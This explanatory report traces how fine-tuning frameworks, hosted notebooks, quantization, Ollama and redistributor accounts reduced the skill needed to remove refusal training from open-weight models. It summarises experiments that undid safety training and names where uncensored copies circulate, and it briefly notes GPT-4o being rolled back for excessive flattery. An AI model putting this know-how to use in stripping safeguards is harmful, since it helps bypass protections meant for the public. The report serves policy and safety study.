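# How Tools, Guides and Ready-Made Models Reduced the Skill Needed to Remove AI Safeguards

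## Open weights, safety training and the skills that removing it once required

An open-weight language model is a text-generating AI model whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen are among the best-known families. Before release, developers usually train such models to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with a crime. Anyone who has the parameters can undo that training. The result is usually called an uncensored model, a term for any model altered or trained so that it seldom refuses. Making one used to require the skills of a machine-learning engineer, and this report examines how much of that skill a person still needs.

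### Weights and the training behind a refusal

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple calculations arranged in layers, each feeding the next. The weights are the numbers that set how strongly each part affects the parts after it. Training adjusts those numbers until the outputs improve, and everything the model has learned, from French grammar to a tendency to refuse certain requests, is stored in them. The weights can be saved as a file. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which describes two open-weight models, lists the larger one at 116.8 billion parameters and about 65 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a cheap memory stick.

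Developers don't have to publish that file. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with more than 100 contributing experts, describes seven levels of access. They range from models that nobody outside the company can use to models released with their weights, training data and code. Chatbots and paid programming interfaces fall in between. Most public releases include the weights but neither the data nor the training code, which is why Bengio and colleagues prefer "open-weight" to "open source".

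Training has two phases. In pre-training, which is long and expensive, a model learns to continue text from a collection of trillions of word fragments. The run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, or about 240 years on a single chip. A pre-trained model has knowledge and fluency but little tendency to refuse requests. Refusals come mostly from post-training, which needs less computing and teaches the model to follow instructions and behave acceptably.

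Much of that teaching is fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model on new examples. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest form of safety training as fine-tuning on harmful queries paired with refusals. The model learns to link certain cues in a request to a refusal, rather than following a written rule. Some of these cues are harmless phrases that happened to appear in the harmful examples, so the trained model also refuses some harmless questions.

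Large developers do more than this. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI first fine-tunes a model on good sample answers, then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones. OpenAI trained its earlier models either to comply fully or to refuse outright. For GPT-5, it changed the reward to r = h × s, where h measures how helpful an answer is and s measures how well it follows the safety policy, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A severe violation gets no reward however helpful it is, because s is zero, while an answer that leaves out the dangerous detail can still score well.

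That change makes compliance harder to measure. Researchers usually report a compliance rate, the share of harmful test prompts that a model answers instead of refusing. A model trained with OpenAI's newer method may reply at length but leave out the harmful details, and a test that only detects flat refusals would count this as compliance.

A little more training can remove safety training partly because safety training seems to change the model rather little. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities and tends to add a thin "wrapper" over them. If so, the knowledge from pre-training is still there, and someone removing the refusals doesn't have to teach the model anything new.

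In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three models to refuse, using three training methods. They found that both the method and the model's architecture changed the internal computation behind a refusal, so a removal technique that works on one model may need adjusting for another. None of the methods achieved all three of the researchers' goals: refusals that do not depend on a few fragile components, no loss of general ability, and behaviour that small edits can correct.

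Some developers also filter dangerous material out of the pre-training data, so the model never learns it and removing safeguards cannot expose it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes joint research in which such filtering resisted hostile fine-tuning more than ten times as well as defences added after training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes from the studies so far that filtering is effective for whole fields of science and engineering but not for simpler dispositions such as refusing harmful requests. An uncensored copy of a filtered model could therefore comply with a dangerous request but have little of the knowledge needed to fulfil it.

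### Holding the file and using a chatbot

When people use a hosted chatbot, they exchange text with a model whose weights stay on the company's computers. The provider can add filters, watch for misuse, close accounts and replace one version with another. Casper and colleagues recount that in April 2025 OpenAI returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside evaluation found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. OpenAI cannot do this with downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Anyone with a copy can switch off an accompanying filter, because it is a separate program, and can also change the weights. OpenAI warned at release that determined attackers could fine-tune the refusals away and that it would be unable to revoke access.

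The distinction between open and closed models is less clear than this suggests, because some companies sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains a private copy and keeps the weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which ten examples and less than 20 cents' worth of OpenAI's service were enough to compromise a model's safety training. It concludes that restricting open weights does not address the underlying weakness. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) concludes from similar work that the problem exists in both settings but is far cheaper to exploit, and irreversible, once the weights are public. The claim about cost seems inconsistent with the 20-cent figure, but the claim about reversibility is sound, since a provider can inspect the uploaded examples, test the resulting model or shut the service down.

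Changing the weights also differs from jailbreaking, which means writing a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse, for instance by framing the request as role-play. A jailbreak leaves the model unchanged, and the provider of a hosted model may block it. Devising one also takes expertise, as Sokhansanj (2025) points out in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*. An altered model answers such requests without a special prompt. The new behaviour is saved in the model file and in every copy, so only the person who altered the model had to know how.

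### How altered models circulate

People publish and download models on sites called model hubs, of which Hugging Face is the largest for language models. A derivative is a model made from another model. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* lists four kinds, and the labels are a fair guide to the vocabulary:

- A finetune is the product of further training, as described above.
- An adapter is a small set of additional numbers. Someone trains these while the original weights stay fixed, and the software combines the two when the model runs. The common type is the low-rank adapter, or LoRA, which may need only millions of new numbers for a model with billions.
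- A quantized model holds the same weights at lower numerical precision, so that it fits on smaller hardware. At 16 bits per parameter gpt-oss-120b would take up about 234 gigabytes. OpenAI stores most of its weights at 4.25 bits, hence the 65.
- A merge combines the weights of two or more models arithmetically, without training.

The list has no separate entry for abliteration, a direct edit of the weights that suppresses refusal without retraining. Visitors also can't tell from the four labels whether a model still has its safeguards, because the labels describe how someone made the derivative but not why. A model tuned for medical notes and a model tuned never to refuse are both finetunes. Hugging Face's general suggestion that publishers upload quantized versions for users with limited computing power also applies to both.

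Several accounts may handle an uncensored model before it reaches a user. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of altered models on Hugging Face, distinguishes accounts that remove safeguards (producers) from accounts that repackage models others have altered (redistributors). Only 24% of the producers also redistribute.

### Skill, money and hardware

Descriptions of how easily safeguards can be removed tend to group several barriers together. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* mentions both skill and money in the phrase "little expertise or cost". The UK AI Security Institute writes that people can remove safeguards "quickly and cheaply", which describes the time and money needed but not who is able to do it.

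Early experiments show that removing safety training was cheap and needed only modest equipment for people who already knew how to do it. In one that Sokhansanj cites, researchers stripped most of the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200. That sum covered computing but not the researchers, whose knowledge kept the bill small. In another, 100 hand-picked examples and about an hour on a consumer graphics card were enough to make Llama 2 comply with nearly every request it had previously rejected. The hour does not reflect the judgement needed to pick the examples.

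A person needs enough hardware both to alter a model and to run it, and altering usually takes more memory. OpenAI states that its larger open-weight model can run on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and that the smaller one can run on machines with as little as 16 gigabytes, which many laptops have. A person with money can rent a bigger chip or hire an engineer, and an engineer who understands adapters and quantization can use a smaller chip.

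Official assessments sometimes name skill as the obstacle. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes certain protective modifications as often reversible by people with "the technical skill to fine-tune models". Bengio and colleagues expect that many users will lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards, and worry more about highly motivated malicious users. The incentive can also change when removal requires less skill, because someone who would never have spent a month learning to fine-tune may well spend ten minutes on a download.

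Defences also depend on this barrier. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a tamper-resistant design can at most make the work onerous. That protects against people who have to do the work themselves, but much less against those who can get a copy from someone who has already done it.

### The work an engineer had to do

Someone who set out to make an uncensored model without ready-made tools faced seven tasks, each with its own ways of going wrong.

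1. Choosing a method. Methods differ in what they demand and in how much they harm a model's other abilities, and the engineer had to judge which one suited the model at hand.
2. Preparing data. A fine-tuned model reproduces the faults of its examples along with their virtues.
3. Setting up software. The training libraries, the graphics chip's driver and the code for that particular model all had to agree with one another.
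4. Training, or editing the weights directly, which meant choosing settings and knowing what a healthy run looks like.
5. Diagnosing failures. A run might stop for lack of memory, or finish normally and yield a model that babbled or went on refusing.
6. Testing. The engineer had to check that the refusals had gone and also that the model could still do its job, and a model can pass one check and fail the other.
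7. Packaging. The files that training software saves are often not the files that an ordinary user's program opens, so someone had to convert them, describe them and upload them.

Diagnosis is probably the hardest of these skills to automate, because whoever writes the script has to foresee the failure. Packaging is easier to hand over, and redistributors on Hugging Face already do it for models that other people altered.

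According to 10a Labs, removing safety training before November 2025 required working knowledge of the internals of transformers, the network design behind most current language models. That description fits direct editing better than fine-tuning, which depended more on familiarity with training software. It also applies only to people who made uncensored models. Those who downloaded one needed no knowledge of transformers, and the 10a Labs survey found such models on Hugging Face from January 2024, the first month it covered.

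### Four levels of skill

The ways of getting an uncensored model fall into four levels, according to how much the person has to know.

| Level | What the person does | What the person has to know |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Devising a removal method | Works out a new way to suppress refusals | How training produces refusals and how a model computes them; research experience |
| 2. Carrying out a method from a paper | Turns a published description into a working model, doing all seven tasks | Machine-learning engineering |
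| 3. Running a prepared tool or notebook | Picks a model and starts code that someone else wrote | How to install software, follow instructions and make sense of an error message |
| 4. Using a finished model | Downloads an altered model and opens it in a program | How to choose a file and install an application |

A notebook here is a document that mixes explanations with code the reader can run step by step. The boundaries between levels are not sharp. If a tool breaks on a new model, its user may need the skills of level 2 rather than level 3, and using a finished model in an awkward format takes more skill than level 4 implies.

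The claim to test is that between 2022 and December 2026 the skill needed to obtain a working uncensored model fell from level 2, carrying out a published method, to level 4, using a finished model. "Obtain" includes getting a model that someone else made, though somebody still has to devise the methods and carry them out. "Working" means that the model seldom refuses and keeps most of its ability. There is good evidence that published models seldom refuse. Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models on unsafe prompts and measured an average compliance rate of 80.0%, against 19.2% for unmodified ones. Compliance rates do not measure whether the answers are correct.

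The claim could be false, or true but less interesting than it sounds. If ready-made uncensored models exist only for old or weak originals, a person who wants an uncensored version of a current model is still at level 3, or even level 2. If such models were already easy to find in 2023, the skill required had fallen by then, and the later tools changed something else, perhaps how many models people alter and how soon after release.

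## 2022 to 2023: The first uncensored models and the fine-tuning tools behind them

The first capable open-weight models had no safeguards to remove. In 2021 EleutherAI, a group of independent researchers, released GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and no post-training. *GPT-J 6B*, the description published with the weights, warns that the model may produce harmful or offensive text and should not be deployed without fine-tuning, supervision or moderation. It also says that GPT-J will not respond to a prompt as ChatGPT does, because it had not been trained to follow instructions. Such a model was a poor assistant because a user who asked how to pick a lock might get directions, or might get more questions about locks.

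According to InfoQ (2021), Aran Komatsuzaki, one of GPT-J's developers, told a user that running the model required a little over 12 gigabytes of memory, but fine-tuning it required Google's specialised AI chips. Connor Leahy, also of EleutherAI, argued that models of this kind were too simple in theory for anyone to keep them from bad actors. Leahy favoured openness because he thought it would let researchers with few resources work on safety.

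### GPT-4chan

Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, fine-tuned GPT-J on an existing collection of posts from /pol/, a message board on the site 4chan known for racist and extremist content. He published the resulting model, GPT-4chan, on June 3, 2022, after about three months of work. Before the release, bots running the model had written some 30,000 posts on the board in a few days. *Automated Trolling* (Vee, 2022) recounts that the board's users eventually spotted the bots, and that Kilcher then adjusted and redeployed them.

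Kilcher also uploaded the finished model to Hugging Face, where anyone could download it. The company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, at first let it stay. In a statement preserved by the AI Incident Database, he required the model's page to warn about its problems and the feature for trying it in a browser to stay off. Within days Hugging Face built a way to restrict access, and soon afterwards disabled the model altogether. Fortune (2022) put the downloads by then at more than 1,000, and The Gradient (2022) at more than 1,400. Other people had already posted copies elsewhere.

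Kilcher asked critics for a concrete instance of harm and said existing models could do anything GPT-4chan could. The Gradient replied that Kilcher had saved other people work by explaining how to make such a model, releasing a trained one and publishing code to run it on a server. None of those steps is trivial for someone who can program but doesn't know AI. That point holds whether or not anyone came to harm, and it applies to every finished model that people have shared since. But GPT-4chan imitated a message board, so few people wanting help with a task would have chosen it.

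### Llama and the models that learned from ChatGPT

Meta announced Llama on February 24, 2023, in sizes up to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to approved researchers. A week later someone posted them on a file-sharing network. Meta had copies taken down from Hugging Face, but the weights were already circulating. Llama was far more capable than GPT-J, but like GPT-J it did not refuse requests and had little ability to follow instructions.

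Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), a Stanford team, showed in *Alpaca* how cheaply the second gap could be closed. They fine-tuned the smallest Llama on 52,000 instructions and answers, which an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, generated from 175 examples written by humans. In a blind comparison by five of the team, Alpaca won 90 times and the OpenAI model 89, though the team acknowledged that the test was small. Willison (2023), in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, saw Alpaca as a sign of how quickly work speeds up once people have a model they can experiment with.

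The Stanford team published its data and training code. It conceded that this could help bad actors, but judged the recipe so simple that releasing them added little risk. The public demonstration had a content filter and a watermark, which the team knew would not restrict people who trained their own copy. The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) reported that the demonstration closed in less than a week, partly because the filters were inadequate, while the code stayed online. Nine months earlier, team member Percy Liang had helped circulate a statement condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan. That statement was about setting bots loose on a message board, so it did not conflict with the Stanford release, but the two cases show how differently researchers regarded a hateful model and a general recipe.

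Other developers soon made similar models, often by training them on answers collected from ChatGPT. Those answers included refusals, so the new models learned to refuse some requests too. Many open-weight models thus acquired safeguards without any safety training of their own.

### Eric Hartford's models and the arguments for them

In 2023, Eric Hartford, an independent developer, set out to make versions without those inherited refusals. The best known derive from WizardLM, one of the models trained on ChatGPT's answers. *Uncensored Models* describes his approach in general terms. The refusals, and as many biased answers as possible, are deleted from the training data, and the model is then trained the same way the original developers trained theirs. Hartford started again from Llama, which had no safeguards, and the new examples added none, so strictly speaking he did not remove safeguards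 from a finished model.

Hartford accepts that a public chatbot should refuse to explain bomb-making, and gives four reasons why uncensored models should exist all the same:

- ChatGPT reflects American popular culture and, in Hartford's view, a liberal political bias, while other countries, parties and religions deserve models of their own.
- Refusals get in the way of legitimate work, such as writing a novel with a murderer in it, and of plain curiosity.
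- A program on someone's own computer should do what its owner wants, as a knife or a car does.
- Anyone who wants to add a different set of values needs an instruction-following model without existing ones to build on.

The first reason alone supports models that refuse different things. Only the fourth explains why building them should involve first making a model that refuses almost nothing, and even the fourth does not explain why most people who download that model would add anything to it. The ownership argument is a strong defence of altering one's own copy, but a much weaker defence of publishing the altered copy for everybody, as Hartford did. A reader also pointed out in a comment under the post that refusals are fairly easy to find in a dataset, but somebody has to decide which answers are biased, and may simply swap one bias for another.

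Hartford published a reply that GPT-4 had written on request, in *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, and judged the original argument stronger. Human critics were more concerned with how people might use the models. According to the First Amendment Coalition's summary of a July 2023 New York Times article, the psychologist Gary Marcus objected that people could easily retrain an uncensored chatbot to spread a chosen falsehood in endless variations. When a reporter for 404 Media asked several models for a plan to round up Jewish people in the United States, ChatGPT declined. Dolphin, a later Hartford model also described as uncensored, first explained what was wrong with the question, but when pressed it suggested which government agencies would have to cooperate.

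### Deleting refusals and adding harmful answers

Hartford and Kilcher both fine-tuned a model that had no refusals, but on very different material. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, treats the two practices as separate techniques. The first is training on ordinary instruction data with the refusals and moral commentary removed, and the second is training on data that contains harmful content.

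A model trained on data stripped of refusals tends to answer requests, because the data contains thousands of requests that were all answered. When it answers a harmful request, it draws on what it learned in pre-training. Harmful training data, by contrast, supplies examples of harmful answers, and may make a model produce such content more readily or fluently. GPT-4chan is an extreme case, since its output was routinely hateful.

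Fine-tuning on data with the refusals removed suits developers who start from a base model, which has only been pre-trained. If a model has already learned to refuse, leaving refusals out of the new data does not directly train it to stop. In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2 along with chat versions that it had trained extensively to refuse. Developers could still apply Hartford's approach to the base model, but the chat versions already followed instructions well, which made them more attractive to anyone who could remove the refusals.

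### What frameworks and notebooks did for the engineer

Fine-tuning software takes a small batch of examples, compares the model's predictions with the answers in them, calculates how each adjustable number in the model contributed to the error, changes those numbers slightly, and repeats the process with the next batch. It also needs a good deal of other code to load the weights, convert text into numbers, divide the work among chips and save progress in case of a crash. A fine-tuning framework provides all of this code ready-made. The user writes a short configuration naming the model and the data and setting a few values, such as how many times to go through the examples. The Stanford team used Hugging Face's framework for Alpaca, along with standard techniques for spreading a model over several chips.

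Frameworks also took over much of the work of fitting a model into memory. Full fine-tuning has to hold every weight, along with the corrections that training calculates for each one. The low-rank adapters described earlier avoid most of this. One layer of an ordinary model computes h = Wx, where x is the input, h is the output and W is a large table of weights. With an adapter, this becomes h = Wx + BAx. W stays fixed, and training changes only A and B, which are long, thin tables. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If A has 8 rows and B has 8 columns, together they hold 65,536, which is 256 times fewer.

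Because W doesn't change, the software can also store it at low precision. According to *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023), a 70-billion-parameter model needs 70 to 80 gigabytes of memory with 8-bit weights, and 35 or more with 4-bit weights. Engineers once had to know how to combine these techniques, but a framework offers the combination as a configuration option.

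A hosted notebook removes most of the remaining set-up. It opens in a browser and runs on a provider's computer, where the graphics chip, its driver and the main libraries are already in place. Whoever writes the notebook can also fill in the configuration, so the reader only has to run the steps in order, which is level 3 on the skill scale above. *Badllama 3* (2024) found that a free notebook service was enough to remove the safeguards of a small Llama 3 model, and reported that the computing time for such work fell from hundreds of hours in 2022 to minutes in 2024.

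People built these tools for ordinary customisation, which the models' developers encouraged. Meta recommended fine-tuning for particular products in its guide to Llama 2 and published code for doing so. OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 Turbo was even simpler to use. In 2023, customers supplied the examples and could choose only one setting, the number of training passes through them.

People using these tools still had to choose the examples, judge the result and repair failed runs. Hartford's account shows how much work this could take in 2023, even with published code to follow. Hartford adapted a script someone else had written for a different model, rented a data-centre machine and installed a set of packages. The training then ran extremely slowly, until Hartford and some friends traced the cause to data moving back and forth between the main processor and the graphics chips.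 A bug then kept the finished model from saving properly, and Hartford had to work around it by hand.

Comments under the post suggest that some readers still couldn't make an uncensored model on their own. One had plenty of hardware for training and asked Hartford to help make an uncensored model for programming. Another, writing in French, thanked Hartford, admitted to not knowing enough to apply the instructions, and planned to return in a few weeks. Neither equipment nor a detailed explanation was enough for these readers, though two comments are weak evidence about anyone else. Both could have downloaded Hartford's finished models from Hugging Face, so for models of that generation, level 4 was already open in 2023, at least to people who knew how to run a downloaded model.

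### Three experiments of October 2023

Hartford's approach left open whether anyone could remove refusals that a developer had deliberately trained into released weights. Three groups of researchers answered that question in the same month by training models on harmful examples. Lermen and colleagues used Llama 2-Chat. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, used the smallest Llama 2-Chat and, through OpenAI's service, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, used eight models from five organisations in the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates.

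| Experiment | Model | What the researchers measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat, 7 billion parameters | Share of 330 harmful instructions that drew an answer with the worst harm score | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | The same | 1.8% | 91.8% |
| Yang and colleagues | Eight models, 7 and 13 billion parameters | Share of 200 sensitive questions where the answer broke safety rules | 0 to 25.5% | 98.0 to 99.5% |
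| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat, 70 billion parameters | Share of 783 harmful prompts refused | 95% | 0.6% |

The rows are not directly comparable. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 5 and counted only those rated 5, which excluded vague or half-hearted answers. Lermen and colleagues counted refusals, first by searching for stock phrases and then by having a person read every response. A model that stopped refusing but answered badly would look fully altered by Lermen's measure but only partly altered by Qi's.

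Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on popular instruction datasets with no harmful examples, including Alpaca. The share of worst-rated answers still rose, from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2-Chat and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Training on data without refusals therefore erodes the refusals a model has already learned, though much less than training on harmful data does. This is their most relevant result for everyday practice, because a company tuning a model for customer service could weaken its safeguards by accident.

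Yang and colleagues showed that more than one developer's methods had this weakness. The altered models answered the test questions, which came from three categories absent from the training examples. Training in English also carried over to questions in Chinese and French. General ability hardly changed, with the average score of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat across six standard tests falling from 55.8 to 55.1.

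They adjusted every weight, using a machine with eight data-centre chips, and did not alter the largest Llama 2 because they lacked the hardware. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* wrongly places what appears to be this experiment on a consumer graphics card. Lermen and colleagues altered the largest version on a single chip, using an adapter and low-precision weights. The comparison gives a fair idea of how much these memory-saving techniques reduced the hardware needed. The model's size did not prevent the removal of its refusals, and the altered model remained useful to an attacker, scoring marginally higher than the original on two tests of general ability.

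None of the three groups asked a novice to try removing the safeguards. The researchers came from universities, IBM and Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, although Simon Lermen, the lead author of the 70-billion-parameter study, had no affiliation. They had to assemble examples, run standard training software and build a credible test, and only the training was routine. Qi and colleagues used Meta's fine-tuning code and published code for reproducing their results. Lermen and colleagues withheld their altered weights, training data and exact methods to prevent misuse. That kept one altered model out of circulation but can't have delayed a competent engineer for long.

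It is harder to establish how far the experiments changed developers' minds. Qi and colleagues informed OpenAI before publication and expected that it might add protections to its service. They had found that mixing 100 safety examples into the 100 harmful ones cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%. That protection works only where the provider runs the training. Lermen and colleagues pointed out that Meta's paper on Llama 2 described its safety training at length without discussing hostile fine-tuning, and they urged developers to test for this risk before releasing weights. When OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025, it warned of the same risk. The papers may have influenced that warning, though newspapers had also been reporting on uncensored chatbots since July 2023.

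Later defences have mostly helped people who want to keep the safeguards. *Safe LoRA* (2024) modifies adapter training so that a model retains its refusals. In one test, a model trained this way on harmful examples ended up about as safe as the original, but someone who wants to remove the refusals will not use the method. Meanwhile, removing safeguards became easier. Lin and colleagues found scripts on hosting platforms that automate the making of uncensored models, and abliteration has since made it possible to remove refusals without training.

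## 2023 to 2024: Compressed copies and programs that run models on a laptop

Hartford's finished models were free to download in 2023, but users still needed a program to run them. A typical release consisted of several large files for use with Python libraries. To run it, a user had to install those libraries, adapt a short script and have a graphics card with enough memory. 10a Labs distinguishes between "published" and "deployable" models, and for most people these were only published. Quantization solved much of the memory problem, and a new file format and the programs built around it removed most of the set-up.

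### How quantization shrinks a model

The space that a model's weights take up follows from a simple formula:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes when each parameter is stored in 16 bits, and 4 gigabytes when each is stored in 4 bits. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory can easily hold the 4-bit version, but it can't fit the 16-bit version alongside its operating system.

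Among the modified models that Sokhansanj catalogued in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, the most common size was 8.1 billion parameters. Each model has a repository, which is its page on Hugging Face together with its files, and the most common repository size was 15.8 gigabytes. At 16 bits per parameter, 8.1 billion parameters take up 16.2 gigabytes, so the two figures are consistent with an uncompressed model. Sokhansanj considers this size a comfortable fit for graphics cards with 16 to 24 gigabytes of memory. That seems optimistic at the lower end, because the program also needs memory for the conversation.

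Quantization rounds a model's weights. In the simplest 4-bit format, the software divides the weights into blocks of 32 and stores one scale, s, for each block. It then replaces each weight w with a whole number q from −8 to 7, chosen so that s × q is as close to w as possible. If s is 0.02, the software stores a weight of 0.071 as 4 and restores it as 0.08. Each additional bit roughly halves the gap between neighbouring values.

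Real 4-bit files are somewhat larger than the formula gives, because they also store the scales and keep some parts of the model at higher precision. Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, compressed the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 from about 16.1 gigabytes to between 4.7 and 5.1, depending on the 4-bit format. With the newer formats, the model's average score on five standard tests fell only from 69.5 to 69.2. It also produced text 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast on a server without a graphics chip, probably because the processor had less data to fetch for each word. With the smallest 3-bit version, the average fell to 65.5, and the score on school mathematics problems dropped from 77.6 to 68.3.

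Compressing an uncensored model by rounding its weights does not bring its refusals back. Lin and colleagues gave 55 harmful prompts to 12 randomly chosen compressed uncensored models and to the models they were compressed from. The compressed versions answered 68.1% of the prompts without a stock refusal phrase, compared with 71.9% for the originals, and the answers were about equally harmful. With so few models, the difference could be due to chance, but a large effect would have shown up.

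### One file and one program

GGUF is a file format that holds a model's weights and the information a program needs to run them, usually in a single file. It is the format used by llama.cpp, a free program that Georgi Gerganov created in 2023 to run models on ordinary computers. The program can treat the file on disk as part of the computer's memory and divide a model between the graphics card and the main memory. A computer with a modest graphics card can therefore run a model too large for the card, though more slowly. Sokhansanj found GGUF files in at least 4,609 of 8,608 repositories, or 53.5%.

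Ollama, a local runner built on llama.cpp, made the process even simpler. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a user can go from installation to a running model with a single command, on anything from a laptop to a rented server. The program downloads models from Ollama's online library, where most files are already quantized. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) adds that several graphical interfaces work with Ollama, and that all the data stays on the machine running it.

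The library includes Dolphin, Hartford's family of uncensored models, although nothing in this software was designed for uncensored models. A user installs Dolphin in the same way as any other model, so running an uncensored model from the library had become no harder than running a censored one.

Choosing a file still takes some knowledge. A model usually comes in many versions, with labels such as "q3_K_M" that mean little to a newcomer, and a few versions do not work. Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, tested 305 files from Ollama's official library on 164 programming tasks and found seven that failed almost completely, including six that solved none. They still produced text at normal speed, so a novice might well have blamed the model or the prompt rather than the file.

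All seven were 2-bit or 3-bit versions of models with at most 4 billion parameters. They made up 2.3% of all the files, but 14.6% of the 48 low-precision files for models that small, the kind a person with an old laptop is most likely to choose. In the cases that Patodiya could trace, the files were intact, but whoever made them had skipped an optional calibration step, which measures which weights matter most and rounds those more carefully. With calibration, one small programming model solved between 76 and 113 tasks at three of the four precision levels where it had previously solved none. These were ordinary models, but uncensored ones go through the same conversion.

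### Producers and redistributors

Most people who run a compressed model did not compress it, and in many cases neither did the person who removed its safeguards. 10a Labs counted 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, an average of 2.4 copies per original. The number of copies varied widely. Other accounts made roughly 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 models, or more than nine per model.

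Only 24% of producers also redistribute. Copying is more concentrated than production: three accounts made 52% of the copies, while 61% of producers published a single model. The three accounts are mradermacher, with 2,905 copies, Triangle104, with 936, and RichardErkhov, with 364. RichardErkhov describes itself as part of mradermacher's team, and those two accounts together made 40% of all copies.

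Uncensored models make up 80% of mradermacher's output and 74% of Triangle104's, but only 6% of RichardErkhov's more than 26,000 models. An account that converts nearly every model will convert uncensored ones too, whether or not its owner is interested in them.

This division of labour reduced the skill needed on both sides. A producer could upload a model in its original format and leave the packaging, the last of the engineer's seven tasks, to a redistributor, who did not need to know how refusals work. A user who wanted a model that nobody had converted could ask mradermacher, which takes public requests and has had about 3,000 discussions with users.

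10a Labs calls redistribution the bottleneck in the supply, because changes at a few accounts would affect more of the available models than action against producers. That is true of existing copies, but the accounts look replaceable, since they save other people time and effort but have no rare skill. According to Sokhansanj, an account called TheBloke made many of the popular quantized models and had become less active by 2025, when mradermacher hosted more modified models than any other account. Hugging Face also offers its own conversion service.

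### Why deleting the original does not delete the model

A compressed copy is a complete model that runs without the original. If a producer or Hugging Face deletes the original, the copies stay on other accounts, in other registries and on the computers of everyone who has downloaded them. Removing the hosted copies would mean finding each one separately, and the downloaded ones can't be recalled.

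Triangle104's profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data. The company writes that the account's 936 copies were themselves copied and still exist elsewhere. This is plausible, because other redistributors used models from the same producers and many users would have kept their files. But the company does not say how many copies it found, so the evidence is thin.

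Deleting every full-precision copy of a model may still make it harder to modify. Rounding cannot be undone, so someone left with a 4-bit copy can run the model but has a poorer starting point for altering it. Sokhansanj writes that fine-tuning, abliteration and merging all work significantly worse on quantized models.

Updates do not reach local installations reliably either. Xu and colleagues scanned the internet daily for a year for Ollama installations that anyone could connect to, and checked whether those with known security flaws were upgraded. For each of the five flaws, under 3% of the affected addresses had been upgraded to a fixed version by the end of the year. Some of the others had gone offline or changed address, so the true rate may be higher. These owners had a good reason to upgrade, so owners asked to delete a model that works as they want would presumably be no more likely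 to comply.

Uncensored models also spread beyond Hugging Face. Lin and colleagues searched five other platforms for the 11,598 they had identified and found 3,826 of them (33%) on at least one.

| Platform | Uncensored models also found there |
|---|---|
| OpenCSG | 2,473 |
| ModelScope | 1,670 |
| Kaggle | 83 |
| John Snow Labs | 78 |
| WiseModel | 1 |

The figures add up to more than 3,826 because some models were on several platforms. Nearly all the spread was to two of the five platforms. Smaller platforms often import models from Hugging Face to fill their catalogues, so many of these copies may come from routine mirroring rather than a wish to preserve uncensored models. Whatever the reason for a copy, it keeps the model available if the original is deleted, unless the platform copies deletions too. Lin and colleagues' broad definition includes some models that never had safeguards,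 such as GPT-J, so the 33% is not limited to models that someone altered. But they searched by author and model name, so they would have missed renamed copies, and they did not include Ollama's library.

### The conflicting evidence on what people download

In Sokhansanj's data, quantized repositories made up 47.5% of the total but drew only 10.1% of tracked downloads. We would expect a larger share if compressed copies were what made uncensored models usable. Sokhansanj concludes that users prefer models of about 8 billion parameters at full or nearly full precision, partly because these are better for further modification, and that the number of quantized versions does not reflect actual use.

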